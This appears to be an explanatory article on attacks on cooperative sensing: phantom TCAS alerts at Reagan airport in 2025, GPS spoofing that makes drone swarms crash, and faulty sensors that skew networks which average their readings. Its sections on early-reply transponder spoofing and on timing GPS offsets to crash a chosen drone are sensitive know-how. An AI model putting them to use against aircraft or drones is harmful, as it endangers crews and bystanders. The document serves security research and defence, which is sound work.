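All 110 messages described the intruder as an aircraft with an older transponder, and 106 of them put it at 2,300 feet. The other four, all from one airliner, gave 2,500 feet, probably because of a transmission error. Transponders calculate altitude by assuming a standard air pressure. Corrected for the actual pressure that morning, 2,300 feet was about 1,950 feet above sea level. Two of the crews reported being at about 1,100 to 1,200 feet. TCAS therefore detected an aircraft above them and ordered them to descend,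 although they were already low over the Potomac.

One hundred of the messages contained a usable distance. The reported distance never exceeded one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres), and the median was 370 metres. One pilot said the intruder was at eleven o'clock, slightly left of straight ahead, which agrees with most of the directions in the messages. No crew saw it, and the controllers knew of no aircraft there.

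Three of the airliners broke off their landings immediately after the advisory and climbed away to try again, a manoeuvre called a go-around. In a letter, U.S. Representatives Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson (2025) also mention three go-arounds but count ten resolution advisories. Their figures come from a briefing by the FAA, the US aviation authority. The figures cover the first week of March and include Coast Guard aircraft, which may explain the higher number.

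### Interference or injected aircraft?

A fault in the airliners' own equipment is unlikely. Bombardier and Embraer built the affected aircraft between 2004 and 2021, and the same fault would have had to appear in many of them on the same morning.

A real aircraft doesn't fit the evidence well either. Visibility was at least three nautical miles, so the crews should have been able to see an aircraft that close. A single crew's failure to see an aircraft is only weak evidence that none was there. CBS News' *Marine One's warning calls before mishap went unheard* describes a near miss at the same airport on 4 August 2026, when an airliner took off as the president's helicopter left the White House. The airliner's crew received a traffic warning but never saw the helicopter, which was about 0.8 miles away at its closest. But at Reagan in 2025, several crews and the controllers would all have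 had to miss the same aircraft repeatedly over three hours.

If a stationary transmitter had answered with the normal delay, circles drawn around the airliners at the reported distances would have met at one point. Longo and colleagues found that they did not. The intruder seemed to move along with each airliner. A fast drone could in theory produce this pattern, but it would have to carry a suitable transponder, follow one airliner after another and hold its altitude almost perfectly. The researchers therefore think the more likely source was a transmitter on the ground that answered early and always reported the same altitude. Aireon, which tracks aircraft by satellite, couldn't say for certain what the intruder was, but thought it might have been a transmitter used "for testing or spoofing".

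The researchers built such a transmitter in the laboratory to find out whether it could have caused the alerts. Answering early is harder with the older format because a transponder waits only 3 microseconds before it replies, and skipping that wait makes a false aircraft appear only about 450 metres closer. The attacker can gain more time by answering before the question is complete, which in theory can make the aircraft appear more than 3.5 kilometres closer than the transmitter. In the laboratory, the version of the attack that best matches the events at Reagan reduced the apparent distance by 1.9 kilometres. A transmitter about 2 kilometres from the approach path could therefore have produced a false aircraft that seemed to be right beside an airliner.

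According to Larsen and Thompson, however, the FAA analysed the radio signals and traced the false alerts to counter-drone equipment that the Secret Service had activated at a nearby Defense Department site. The FAA had approved the equipment for a particular frequency range, with filters to keep its signals out of neighbouring frequencies. It concluded that the Secret Service had operated the equipment outside the agreed conditions, and said it had received no notice of the activation.

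Senator Ted Cruz likewise blamed counter-drone equipment, which he said the Secret Service and the Navy had been testing. The Secret Service denied carrying out tests that day, but this does not rule out that the equipment was in use for another reason. In their letter, Larsen and Thompson asked whether the Secret Service had activated the equipment for a test or in response to a possible drone.

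The counter-drone equipment could also have been the transmitter that Longo and colleagues describe. Noise is unlikely to have produced the same altitude in 106 out of 110 messages, although it can block transponder signals and, because the older format has no error check, a stray pulse may occasionally pass for part of an answer. Something probably sent well-formed answers, but the public account of the FAA's analysis doesn't specify what signals the Secret Service's equipment transmitted. Longo and colleagues suggest that a counter-drone system could in principle create false traffic on purpose to keep aircraft away from a protected area, but they have no direct evidence that this equipment did so.

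The researchers nevertheless write of "compelling evidence" for a cyberattack, which goes further than the data allow. The broadcasts contain what each TCAS unit measured, which would look the same whether the sender was a hostile state, a criminal or a government agency with badly configured equipment. The researchers accept that finding a transmitter doesn't establish who was behind it, and mention that a foreign state might place one near a protected site to cast suspicion on the US government. Given the FAA's finding, an accident with government equipment seems more likely.

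Neither the FAA nor the National Transportation Safety Board had published an explanation when Longo and colleagues wrote their paper, presented in February 2026. The Department of Homeland Security told congressional staff in April 2025 that it had opened an internal investigation, but it doesn't seem to have published any findings. The researchers also reported that CISA was updating its advisory. The copy of CISA's data file in one public vulnerability database lists only the advisory's original version.

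### Locating the transmitter from the victims' own alerts

The FAA needed special equipment and trained staff to trace the signals at Reagan. Longo and colleagues propose a quicker method that uses only the broadcasts from the affected airliners. A single broadcast doesn't locate the transmitter reliably, because the attacker can falsify the distance and TCAS measures direction imprecisely. But airliners pass the transmitter at different points, so the directions they report should cross near it.

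The method, which statisticians call a particle filter, starts with 1,000 guesses about the transmitter's position. Each guess has a weight $w$, and all the weights are equal at first. For each broadcast, a program updates the weight of every guess:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} \times L_{\text{direction}} \times L_{\text{distance}}.$$

$L_{\text{direction}}$ is 1 if the guess lies within 6 degrees of the reported direction. It falls as the difference grows and is close to zero beyond 27 degrees. $L_{\text{distance}}$ is 1 if the guess is at a distance from which the attacker could have produced the reported distance, and close to zero otherwise. For example, if an airliner reports an intruder at 370 metres and the attacker can appear at most 2.4 kilometres closer, the transmitter should be between 370 metres and about 2.8 kilometres away. The program then replaces very unlikely guesses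 with new ones near the more likely guesses. After several broadcasts, most guesses should lie close to the transmitter.

The researchers tested this in 300,000 simulated incidents, each with a stationary transmitter and between two and ten airliners. For the type of attack that best matches the events at Reagan, the median error was 855 metres. It was 332 metres when the attacker could appear only slightly closer, and 1,205 metres when the attacker could answer as early as theoretically possible. Errors in a real incident may be larger, because the simulation assumed that 10 percent of the reported directions were completely wrong, whereas about a third were outliers at Reagan.

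The method assumes that the transmitter doesn't move. When the researchers simulated moving transmitters, the search area was typically about 30 times larger, so investigators who get a very large area can infer that the transmitter is probably moving.

The method narrowed the search in the Reagan data to 4.3 square kilometres after two airliners had received alerts, less than 40 minutes after the first alert. The program calculated only a 33 percent probability that the transmitter was inside this area, so by that estimate the transmitter was more likely to be outside it.

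The best estimate of the transmitter's position, using all the data, was about 890 metres from the centre of P-56B, a no-fly zone around the US Naval Observatory, where the vice president lives. The researchers also give P-56B a score of 94.1 percent. This score only compares the zone with an equally large area around the most likely position, and is not the probability that the transmitter was in the zone. The Observatory is a Navy site, so the result would fit the FAA's account of equipment at a Defense Department site, but it is far too imprecise to identify a building.

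A false aircraft that imitates a modern transponder would defeat the method, because airliners then broadcast the intruder's address but not its distance or direction. Longo and colleagues propose a new type of broadcast that always includes distance and direction, and they want airliners to send it for traffic advisories as well. The current standard has unused message types that could carry the new broadcast. Until it is adopted, controllers could ask pilots to read the distance and direction from their displays.

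### Checks that airliners could make themselves

Even a fast search begins only after the first crews have received false advisories. Authentication could prevent many of these, but the TCAS standard requires a unit to accept every correctly addressed message. If new units authenticated messages but still accepted older transponders, an attacker could pose as an aircraft with an older one. If the units rejected older transponders, TCAS would no longer warn crews about real aircraft that still use them, and designers reasonably prefer a false alarm to a missed aircraft. ACAS X won't change this soon, since it will have to work alongside TCAS for decades.

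Longo and colleagues (2024) therefore recommend cross-checks that airlines could add one aircraft at a time. An airliner could measure whether a signal arrives from above or below. At Reagan, the false aircraft seemed to be several hundred feet above the airliners, while signals from a transmitter on the ground would have come from below. To pass this check, an attacker who wanted to force a descent would have to place the antenna above the airliner.

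The airliner could also measure the frequency of the reply. An aircraft flying towards a transmitter receives a slightly higher frequency than was sent, and this shift depends on how fast the two are approaching each other. An intruder that seems to stay beside the airliner should cause almost no shift, but a stationary transmitter ahead would cause a noticeable one. An attacker could adjust the frequency to hide this, but would have to keep adjusting it as the airliner's speed and direction changed.

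Other researchers have suggested that aircraft compare the traffic they detect, so that several of them would have to confirm an intruder. This would expose a false aircraft that only one airliner can detect, but it would also give an attacker more messages to forge. The checks on angle and frequency avoid that problem because they use only the airliner's own measurements, but Longo and colleagues did not test either check. Tests would above all need to measure how often the checks reject a real aircraft, because the crew would get no warning of an aircraft that had been rejected.

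## A drone swarm with one misled member

An attacker can feed a false position to a drone swarm by deceiving one member's GPS receiver. That drone then sends the wrong position to the others, so the attacker does not need to forge a message or steal a key. In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) simulated attacks in which the deceived drone flies on while one of its neighbours crashes. *SwarmFuzz* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) had already described the problem and a first tool for finding it.

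### Why civilian GPS can be spoofed

A GPS satellite continuously broadcasts its position and the time. The receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies this by the speed of light, $c$, to get the distance to the satellite. Its own clock is never exactly right, so every distance contains the same unknown error:

$$c\,(t_{\text{received}} - t_{\text{sent}}) = R + c\,b,$$

where $R$ is the true distance and $b$ is the clock error. Signals from four satellites give the receiver four equations, enough to find $b$ and its own three coordinates. Radio waves cover 10 metres in about 33 nanoseconds, so tiny changes in the arrival times can move the calculated position by several metres.

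A GPS receiver sends no queries, so an attacker doesn't have to answer one within microseconds, as they would to deceive an airliner's TCAS. GPS signals come from satellites about 20,000 kilometres away and are weak when they reach the ground. A nearby transmitter can jam them with noise, which leaves the receiver without a position. In a spoofing attack, the transmitter sends stronger signals in the same format. The receiver locks onto these and calculates whatever position the attacker has chosen. Civilian GPS signals carry no authentication that would expose the forgery.

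According to the encyclopedia article *GNSS spoofing*, Europe's Galileo satellites introduced an authentication feature in 2025 that lets suitable receivers tell genuine signals from forged ones. But *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025) notes that few receivers support authentication yet, and that attackers can still record genuine signals and replay them. A replayed signal passes the check but arrives late, which makes the satellite seem farther away. A time stamp, the usual defence against replay, is less useful here because the receiver normally gets the time from the same signals.

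### How a swarm controller chooses a velocity

In a distributed swarm, each drone calculates its own next move, partly from the positions and velocities that the others broadcast. No leader or ground station steers the drones. The robots in *Flocking algorithm for autonomous flying robots* (2013) located their neighbours by subtracting one GPS position from another, so an error in either position carried over into the result.

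Yao and colleagues describe the velocity that a drone chooses as the sum of three main terms:

$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{v}_{\text{goal}} + \mathbf{v}_{\text{avoid}} + \mathbf{v}_{\text{formation}}.$$

The goal term points towards the destination. The avoidance term pushes the drone away from obstacles and from neighbours that are too close, while the formation term pulls it towards neighbours that are too far away. These terms often conflict, so the designers have to choose a weight for each.

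The researchers tested two well-known controllers. The one they call Vicsek prioritises keeping the formation. *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* (Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues, 2018) describes its design and outdoor flights with 30 drones. The physicist Tamás Vicsek was part of that team. The other controller, Olfati-Saber, dates from 2002 and prioritises avoiding collisions, treating obstacles and neighbours as sources of forces that repel or attract the drone. As tested, both controllers avoid collisions using GPS positions alone, so a drone has no separate way of noticing that it is about to hit something.

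### Drone 4 receives false signals and drone 5 crashes

In Yao and colleagues' main example, five drones using the Vicsek controller are making a delivery, and an obstacle is in drone 5's path. The controller would normally steer drone 5 around it, but when the attacker displaces drone 4, drone 5 flies into the obstacle.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Drone 5 flies north at 4 metres per second towards a round obstacle with a radius of 1.5 metres. The obstacle is 40 metres ahead, so drone 5 will reach it in ten seconds. The avoidance term pushes drone 5 west at 0.5 metres per second. Drone 4 is 12 metres to the east, and the formation term pulls drone 5 towards it at 0.1 metres per second for each metre of gap beyond 10 metres, or 0.2 metres per second in total. Drone 5 therefore drifts west at 0.3 metres per second and passes 3 metres from the obstacle's centre,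 clearing its edge by 1.5 metres.

The attacker now makes drone 4's receiver calculate a position 10 metres too far east. Drone 4 broadcasts that position, and the gap appears to be 22 metres.

| Part of drone 5's velocity, in metres per second | With drone 4's correct position | With drone 4's position shifted 10 metres east |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 4 north | 4 north |
| Avoidance | 0.5 west | 0.5 west |
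| Formation | 0.2 east | 1.2 east |
| Sum | 4 north, 0.3 west | 4 north, 0.7 east |

If the false signals last for $t$ of the ten seconds, drone 5 passes the obstacle's centre at a distance of

$$x = 0.7\,t - 0.3\,(10 - t) = t - 3$$

metres to the east, where a negative number means west. It hits the obstacle if $x$ lies between −1.5 and 1.5, so the false signals have to last between 1.5 and 4.5 seconds. If they last all ten seconds, drone 5 passes 7 metres to the east and nothing happens.

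The example holds everything else constant, but a real controller recalculates all the terms continuously, and drone 4 also changes its own course because of the false position. The avoidance term would normally grow as drone 5 approached the obstacle, but in the simulations the other terms sometimes still outweighed it.

Drone 4's software works correctly and reports the position its receiver calculated. The error therefore passes through encryption and signing (including MAVLink's) undetected. Drone 5 also follows its program correctly. Investigators who examined the wreck would have little reason to suspect drone 4, which hit nothing.

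The drones wouldn't discover the error by comparing messages either. Many methods for handling Byzantine faults look for a member that sends conflicting messages, but here every drone receives the same false position, so they all agree on a wrong value, as with Lamport and colleagues' faulty radar.

### How the two tools find vulnerable pairs

In a swarm of 15 drones, there are 210 ways to choose one drone to deceive and another to crash. For each pair, the false signals can start at many different times and last for different periods. Simulating one mission takes about two minutes, so trying every combination is impractical. Yao and colleagues built two fuzzers for designers who want to check a mission before flying it. Fuzzers are programs that test software by running it with many different inputs until something goes wrong.

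The first tool, SwarmFuzzGraph, starts from an attack-free mission and finds the moment when the drones are closest together on average. For each pair, it works out whether displacing one drone would draw the other towards the obstacle. These influences form a network, which the tool analyses with PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. A drone gets a high score if displacing it would endanger many others. The tool starts with the drone that passes closest to the obstacle and pairs it with the drone that scores highest in combination with it. It then adjusts the timing of the false signals step by step, each time in the direction that brings the second drone closer to the obstacle.

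The second tool, SwarmFuzzBinary, does not use the network. For each pair, it compares a mission without false signals to one with them throughout. If the second drone passes the obstacle on different sides in the two missions, some duration in between should make it crash. In the example above, drone 5 passes to the west without false signals and to the east if they last ten seconds. The tool would next try five seconds, and drone 5 would pass 2 metres east of the centre, just clear of the edge. The tool would then halve the duration to 2.5 seconds, and drone 5 would hit the obstacle. SwarmFuzzBinary does not have to be adjusted to a particular controller, but because it tries every pair, it took about four times as many simulation runs as the first tool.

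### What the tools found

The team used a simulator called SwarmLab to run 100 missions for each combination of swarm size and false offset. Without an attack, none of the missions ended in a collision. The table shows the percentage of missions in which each tool found at least one successful attack.

| Controller | Tool | False offset | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
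| Vicsek | SwarmFuzzGraph | 5 metres | 21 | 36 | 54 |
| Vicsek | SwarmFuzzGraph | 10 metres | 49 | 59 | 74 |
| Vicsek | SwarmFuzzBinary | 5 metres | 28 | 42 | 83 |
| Vicsek | SwarmFuzzBinary | 10 metres | 49 | 65 | 94 |
| Olfati-Saber | SwarmFuzzBinary | 5 metres | 61 | 87 | 97 |
| Olfati-Saber | SwarmFuzzBinary | 10 metres | 75 | 99 | 100 |

On average, SwarmFuzzGraph succeeded in 48.8 percent of the Vicsek missions and in none of the Olfati-Saber missions. SwarmFuzzBinary succeeded in 60.2 percent with Vicsek and 86.5 percent with Olfati-Saber. A designer who had only SwarmFuzzGraph would have concluded that Olfati-Saber was safe, so a test of this kind that finds no successful attacks is weak evidence of safety.

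The percentages are the share of missions in which a systematic search found a weak point. An attacker who chose the drones and the timing at random would succeed much less often. For five Vicsek drones and a 10-metre offset, a random search found a successful attack in 8 percent of missions, compared with 49 percent for SwarmFuzzGraph.

It is harder to say which controller is safer, because their missions differed. The Vicsek missions had one obstacle on a route of about 230 metres, whereas the Olfati-Saber missions had 14 obstacles in an area 300 metres square. The researchers also counted missions in which a drone stopped making progress towards its destination without crashing. They attribute the higher rate for Olfati-Saber to its drones also hitting each other, since five drones form ten pairs that could collide. That is plausible, but the additional obstacles may have contributed.

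Under Vicsek, crashes happened when the pull of the formation drew a drone into the obstacle. Under Olfati-Saber, a drone sometimes stopped in front of an obstacle, hemmed in by its neighbours, until another drone flew into it. In other cases, two drones collided when their paths crossed as they went around an obstacle. The false signals lasted 8 seconds on average in the successful attacks on Vicsek and 1.15 seconds in those on Olfati-Saber.

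Larger swarms were more vulnerable, whereas with plain averaging each additional honest report reduces the effect of a false one. Yao and colleagues attribute this to how close the drones come to the obstacle. Even without an attack, at least one drone passed within 4 metres of it in 20 percent of missions with five drones, 65 percent with 10 and 98 percent with 15. Every swarm started within the same 50-metre range, so larger swarms were denser. A large swarm that spread out more might well be safer, but the researchers didn't test this. A larger false offset also made attacks easier, though 5 metres could be enough. With that offset, the tool always found a way to cause a crash in five-drone missions where a drone would have passed within 3 metres of the obstacle without an attack.

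### How realistic is the attacker?

In all these tests the attacker knows the swarm's route, the obstacle's coordinates and which controller the drones use. Yao and colleagues suggest that the attacker could place the obstacle and could infer the route from simulations that the operator ran beforehand. Inferring the route this way requires access to the operator's data. The researchers had no GPS transmitter, so they changed the drone's position readings in software. They also left out wind and other environmental disturbances.

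The attacker must also deceive one drone without affecting its neighbours. The researchers cite an experiment in which a weak spoofing signal had no effect on receivers two metres away. But a transmitter that weak would presumably have to stay very close to a moving drone. Park and Yoo (2026) infer in *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* that when drones fly tens of metres apart, a transmitter meant for only one would have to come within tens of metres of it. This is probably the hardest part of the attack to carry out in flight.

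A transmitter that reaches only some of the drones could also do harm. Ranganathan, Belfki and Closas, in *Breaking the Formation*, simulated drones that divide an area among themselves for surveillance. Each drone broadcasts its position, takes responsibility for the points closer to it than to any other drone, and flies to the centre of that region. The drones repeat this until the regions are about equal in size. For some starting positions, falsifying one drone's position in a single round more than tripled the number of rounds needed. In the worst cases, the swarm flew about five times as far as usual. The false positions could also leave blind spots in the final arrangement. Occasionally, though, the drones settled sooner than without the attack.

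### The Hong Kong light show

In one jamming case that Yao and colleagues mention, 46 of 100 drones fell during a light show over Victoria Harbour in Hong Kong on 27 October 2018. McCarthy, Zheng and Tsang, in *HK$1 million in damage caused by GPS jamming*, quoted Anthony Lau of the Hong Kong Tourism Board, who said the drones had technology to send them back to their starting point. He said the interfering signals were so strong that many dropped from the air. A drone normally needs to know its position to fly back, so jamming can also disable this safeguard.

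The public evidence for jamming is mostly circumstantial. The show had gone to plan on the first two evenings, and the organisers blamed GPS interference. An initial police investigation ruled out hacking, according to the South China Morning Post's *Drone display at Hong Kong Wine & Dine Festival cancelled*. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Dozens of Drones Crash after GPS Jammed Causing HK$1M in Damages* reported that the operator, Sky Magic, declined to give details during the criminal investigation. *Hong Kong Drone Light Show Goes Wrong* (Smith, 2018) reported that some experts doubted the interference was deliberate, because the operator had lost contact with only some of the drones. Others pointed to weak GPS reception in parts of the harbour and to the thousands of phones in the crowd.

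Whatever its cause, the Hong Kong failure probably differed in kind from the simulated crashes. Vásárhelyi and colleagues note that the largest drone shows of the time used central control or gave each drone a fixed path in advance. If the Hong Kong show did the same, as its choreography suggests, each drone relied on its own receiver and did not follow its neighbours. A drone that lost its position could then fall without pulling others off course, which would explain why the remaining 54 did not crash. In the simulated swarms, by contrast, drone 5 crashed although its own receiver worked perfectly.

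Jamming is also easier to notice, because a jammed receiver can report that it has no position, while a spoofed one reports a normal position. The distributed swarms in which such an error could spread are still much smaller than the biggest light shows, but they are growing. In *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones*, Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues (2023) flew 100 drones that coordinated their routes among themselves.

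### Detectors on a single drone

Most detectors for GPS spoofing ignore errors of less than about 10 metres, because ordinary GPS can be wrong by that much. A drone flying alone can usually stay far enough from obstacles to tolerate such an error, but a drone in a swarm may have a smaller margin. In simulations for an earlier poster, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2022) found that the drone that crashed under attack would otherwise have passed 1 to 5 metres from the obstacle. A stricter threshold would catch more attacks but also produce more false alarms.

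Yao and colleagues recommend comparing GPS with the drone's other sensors. This may work better against their attack than the 10-metre threshold suggests, because in the simulations the full false offset appears at once. The simulated receiver updates its position 100 times a second, so a shift of 5 metres between two readings would mean the drone had moved at 500 metres per second. Its motion sensors would not have registered that movement. A filter would still have to tolerate jumps in GPS position that no attacker caused, such as when a signal bounces off a building.

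An attacker could avoid the jump by increasing the offset gradually. *Guardian Positioning System* mentions research in which slow changes got past systems that combine GPS with motion sensors. The attacks on Vicsek lasted 8 seconds on average, which might be long enough for this. Those on Olfati-Saber lasted little more than a second, so a gradual version would probably need to last longer. The team tested only constant offsets, so it is difficult to say how much a good motion check would reduce the success rates.

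### Retuned controllers

Designers could also give the formation term less weight near obstacles. In the example with drones 4 and 5, limiting that term to 0.3 metres per second would leave drone 5 drifting west at 0.2 metres per second or faster. It would then pass at least 2 metres from the obstacle's centre, however long the false signals lasted.

Putting collision avoidance ahead of keeping the formation is not a general solution. The Olfati-Saber controller already does this, yet the second tool found more successful attacks on it than on Vicsek. A drone that brakes or swerves to avoid an obstacle can get in the way of its neighbours.

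Yao and colleagues advise developers to account for sensor noise when tuning a controller. Vásárhelyi and colleagues had already done this with a program that ran 15,000 simulated flights for each tuning, with substantial noise and a one-second communication delay, to find settings that kept the flock fast, orderly and free of collisions. They then increased the distance between the drones by hand, because the program tended to pack them as densely as it could. Such tuning prepares a controller for errors that vary and partly cancel out. A spoofed drone's error stays in the same direction for seconds at a time, so designers would have to add such errors to the simulated flights to prepare the controller for them. Keeping the drones further apart and further from obstacles should help against both kinds of error, although the swarm then takes up more space.

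### Measuring the distance between drones

A more direct check is for the drones to measure how far apart they are. Ultra-wideband radios can do this by timing short pulses, without GPS. In the example, drone 5 would measure 12 metres to drone 4 while the reported positions put them 22 metres apart. It could then reject drone 4's position before calculating the formation term. In general, a drone rejects a pair of reported positions $z_i$ and $z_j$ if

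$$\bigl|\,\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert - d_{ij}\,\bigr| > \theta,$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the measured distance and $\theta$ is the error it tolerates. Because normal GPS errors also produce a difference, $\theta$ can't be very small, and an offset of 5 metres is harder to catch than one of 10.

A single distance measurement can reveal only part of an error in position. If the attacker had shifted drone 4 by 10 metres to the north, at a right angle to the line between the two drones, the reported distance would have been 15.6 metres, only 3.6 metres more than the measured distance. A single mismatch also doesn't show which of the two positions is wrong. If drone 4's reported position conflicts with the distances measured by several neighbours in different directions, and those neighbours' own positions are consistent with each other, drone 4 is the likely source of the error, and its neighbours can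 calculate its true position.

This becomes harder when several members report false positions that support each other. Bi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detection and Mitigation of Position Spoofing Attacks on Cooperative UAV Swarm Formations*, argue that comparing pairs is not enough to identify which members are reporting false positions. Their method checks whether any arrangement of the whole swarm could fit both the reported positions and the measured distances. In their tests, it improved the detection rate by up to 65 percent over other methods, and by up to 55 percent when the misreporting members colluded.

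For a single misled drone, ranging seems the most promising of these defences, since the attacker would also have to falsify the distance measurements. But according to Yao and colleagues, none of the mainstream distributed swarms used such a check in 2023.

### When the whole swarm is shifted

Ranging fails if every drone's position is wrong by the same amount. With a common shift $s$, the difference between two reported positions is

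$$(z_i + s) - (z_j + s) = z_i - z_j,$$

so all the distances still match. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, rebuilt Bi and colleagues' detector and exposed it to a slow common shift. It raised the alarm in 1.7 percent of cases, which is below the 5 percent of false alarms they had allowed for. The drones in such a swarm wouldn't be drawn into each other, but the whole formation could hit an obstacle that it knows only by its coordinates.

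This attack requires much more equipment. If one transmitter sends all the false signals, every drone calculates nearly the same position, which obviously conflicts with the measured distances between them. *GNSS-WASP* (Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using a separate transmitter for each satellite. In its experiments, the distance between two spoofed receivers was wrong by only 0.97 metres on average, even a kilometre from the point the signals were set up for.

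To detect a common shift, some of the drones need a reference that doesn't depend on GPS, such as a camera that recognises landmarks or a radio beacon at a known location. In simulations, Park and Yoo combined such references with ranging and recovered the other drones' positions with a median error of 0.39 metres, while false signals were shifting the swarm by about 10 metres. The method fails if an attacker controls most of the references.

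The same researchers also looked for traces in the signals themselves. A satellite is so far away that its signal reaches a small swarm as an almost flat wave. The wave from a nearby transmitter is noticeably curved, so it travels farther to reach a drone off to the side than one at the swarm's centre. For a drone at distance $q$ from the centre, at a right angle to the signal's direction, the extra distance is $q^2/(2d)$, where $d$ is the distance to the transmitter. If $q$ is 45 metres and $d$ is 5 kilometres, that is about 20 centimetres. The attacker can't remove this difference by delaying the signal, because the delay affects all the drones equally.

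In simulations with 16 drones flying straight, Park and Yoo detected the attack in 13 to 60 percent of ten-second periods. They detected it every time when the swarm turned in formation and its receivers measured signal frequency very precisely. An attacker can still avoid detection by moving the transmitters further away, and the distance needed grows with the square of the swarm's width.

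## Faulty sensors in networks that average their readings

Sensors can also send false readings when nobody has tampered with them, for example because of a flat battery. A wireless sensor network consists of small battery-powered devices, called nodes, that measure something such as temperature and send the result by radio. If the nodes average their readings to agree on a value, one stuck sensor can pull them all away from the true value, as the false report of 602 did with the drones.

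### Great Duck Island and the redwood tree

*An Analysis of a Large Scale Habitat Monitoring Application* (Szewczyk, Mainwaring and colleagues, 2004) describes a sensor network on Great Duck Island, off the coast of Maine. The ecologist John Anderson wanted to know which burrows the island's petrels were using, without disturbing the birds. In the summer and autumn of 2003, the team placed 150 nodes, some in burrows and some on the surface, and collected more than 650,000 observations in four months.

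The following summer, the team recovered 78 of the nodes. Seventeen had visible drops of water inside, although leaks were associated with a shorter working life in only one group of nodes. Animals had shortened or removed 59 of the antennas. Many readings also never arrived. One of the two networks, in which nodes relayed each other's data, sometimes delivered no readings for at least six hours, probably because the equipment that collected and forwarded them had failed.

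*A Macroscope in the Redwoods* (Tolle, Polastre and colleagues, 2005) describes 33 sensor nodes attached to a 70-metre redwood in California. For 44 days in spring 2004, each node was supposed to measure temperature, humidity and light every five minutes. The team obtained 820,700 readings, 49 percent of the possible total.

Some sensors never produced a normal value, and others went wrong shortly before they stopped working. Most of the abnormal readings came from nodes with failing batteries. A fresh battery supplied about 3 volts, and once the voltage fell to about 2.4, the node's temperature reading began to climb far above the normal range. The team discarded every reading taken when the voltage was outside the range between these two values, which removed nearly all the abnormal readings.

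### How often sensors fail, and how

*Sensor Faults* (Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan, 2010) searches the data from four deployments for three types of fault: spikes, noise and constant values. It also describes calibration faults but does not count them. *Sensor Network Data Fault Types* (Ni, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2009) gives a broader catalogue with examples from real deployments.

| Fault | What the readings look like | Known causes |
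|---|---|---|
| Spike | One reading jumps, and the next is normal again | Short circuits, software errors |
| Noise | Readings scatter much more widely than usual | Low battery, short circuits |
| Constant value | The same very high or very low value, many times in a row | Low battery, faulty converter from analogue to digital |
| Offset | Every reading is wrong by the same amount | Poor calibration |
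| Gain error | Changes appear larger or smaller than they are | Poor calibration |
| Drift | The error changes during the deployment | Calibration that no longer fits the sensor |

The share of faulty readings differed enormously between the four deployments:

| Deployment | Sensors examined | Main fault | Share of readings affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SensorScope, outdoor weather stations | Temperature at 64 stations, six months | Spikes | About 0.01 percent |
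| Great Duck Island, an earlier network | 15 nodes, three months | Spikes | About 0.05 percent for light, less for humidity and pressure |
| Intel's laboratory in Berkeley | Temperature at 54 nodes, about five weeks | Noise and constant values | Close to 20 percent |
| Buoys on Lake Fulmor, California | Chlorophyll at nine buoys, about a day | Noise and constant values | Up to 35 percent at the worst buoy |

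Most of the difference comes from how long a fault lasts. A spike spoils one reading, but a flat battery or a faulty converter spoils every reading until someone notices. The Intel nodes produced only six spikes, and nearly all their faulty readings came from the last few days, when the batteries were running out. On the lake, faulty converter boards affected four of the nine buoys, and one sensor reported four to five times the real concentration.

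These rates are rough. Nobody had a record of the true temperatures, so Sharma and colleagues counted readings that looked abnormal, either by fixed rules or by eye. This method could count a rare but real event as a fault, and it would probably miss a constant offset, because a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high still follows the normal daily rise and fall in temperature. The networks are also about twenty years old. Flat batteries and leaking cases remain plausible causes of faults today, but a modern network could have quite different rates.

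### Averaging with a stuck sensor

On Great Duck Island and in the redwood, the nodes sent their readings to a central computer. A network can also combine the readings itself, which saves messages and avoids depending on a single computer. The usual method is average consensus, the same repeated averaging as in the drone example, except that each node uses only its own value and those of its neighbours, the nodes it hears directly. In symbols, node $i$ calculates

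$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t),$$

where $t$ is the round, $j$ runs over node $i$ and its neighbours, and the weights $w_{ij}$ add up to 1.

Suppose five nodes can all hear each other and give every value the same weight. Four of them measure 20, 21, 19 and 20 degrees, and the fifth is stuck at 85. After one round, the four working nodes hold

$$\frac{20+21+19+20+85}{5} = 33.$$

What happens next depends on which part of the fifth node has failed. If only its sensor is broken and its software follows the rule, it also moves to 33, and the network stops there, 13 degrees too high. If the node keeps sending 85, the others move to 43.4 in the second round and 51.7 in the third. After $t$ rounds they hold

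$$x(t) = 85 - 65 \times 0.8^{\,t},$$

which is about 78 after ten rounds and 84 after twenty. The four correct sensors have then lost all influence on the result. A designer could prevent this by having each node measure once, then update only by averaging, but that wouldn't help if the node's software had frozen too.

### Discarding the extremes

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a rule called W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced) that removes extreme values before averaging. The designer chooses a number $F$, the most faulty neighbours that any working node should be able to tolerate. In each round, a node does the following:

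1. It compares its neighbours' values with its own.
2. Among the values above its own, it discards the $F$ highest, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$.
3. Among the values below its own, it discards the $F$ lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$.
4. It averages the remaining values with its own.

The node doesn't need to know which neighbour is faulty or how the rest of the network is connected. With $F = 1$, the example now goes differently:

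| Node's own value | Discarded above | Discarded below | Values averaged | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 85 | 19 | 20, 20, 21 | 20.33 |
| 21 | 85 | 19 | 20, 20, 21 | 20.33 |
| 19 | 85 | None | 19, 20, 20, 21 | 20.00 |
| 20 | 85 | 19 | 20, 20, 21 | 20.33 |

In the following rounds, the third node moves to 20.25 and then 20.31, and all four settle on 20.33. The stuck node can keep sending 85 indefinitely without changing their values.

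The result is slightly off, since the average of the four correct readings is 20. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) points out that no resilient algorithm can guarantee the exact average. LeBlanc and colleagues guarantee only that the working nodes agree and that their values stay within the range of their first readings, here 19 to 21.

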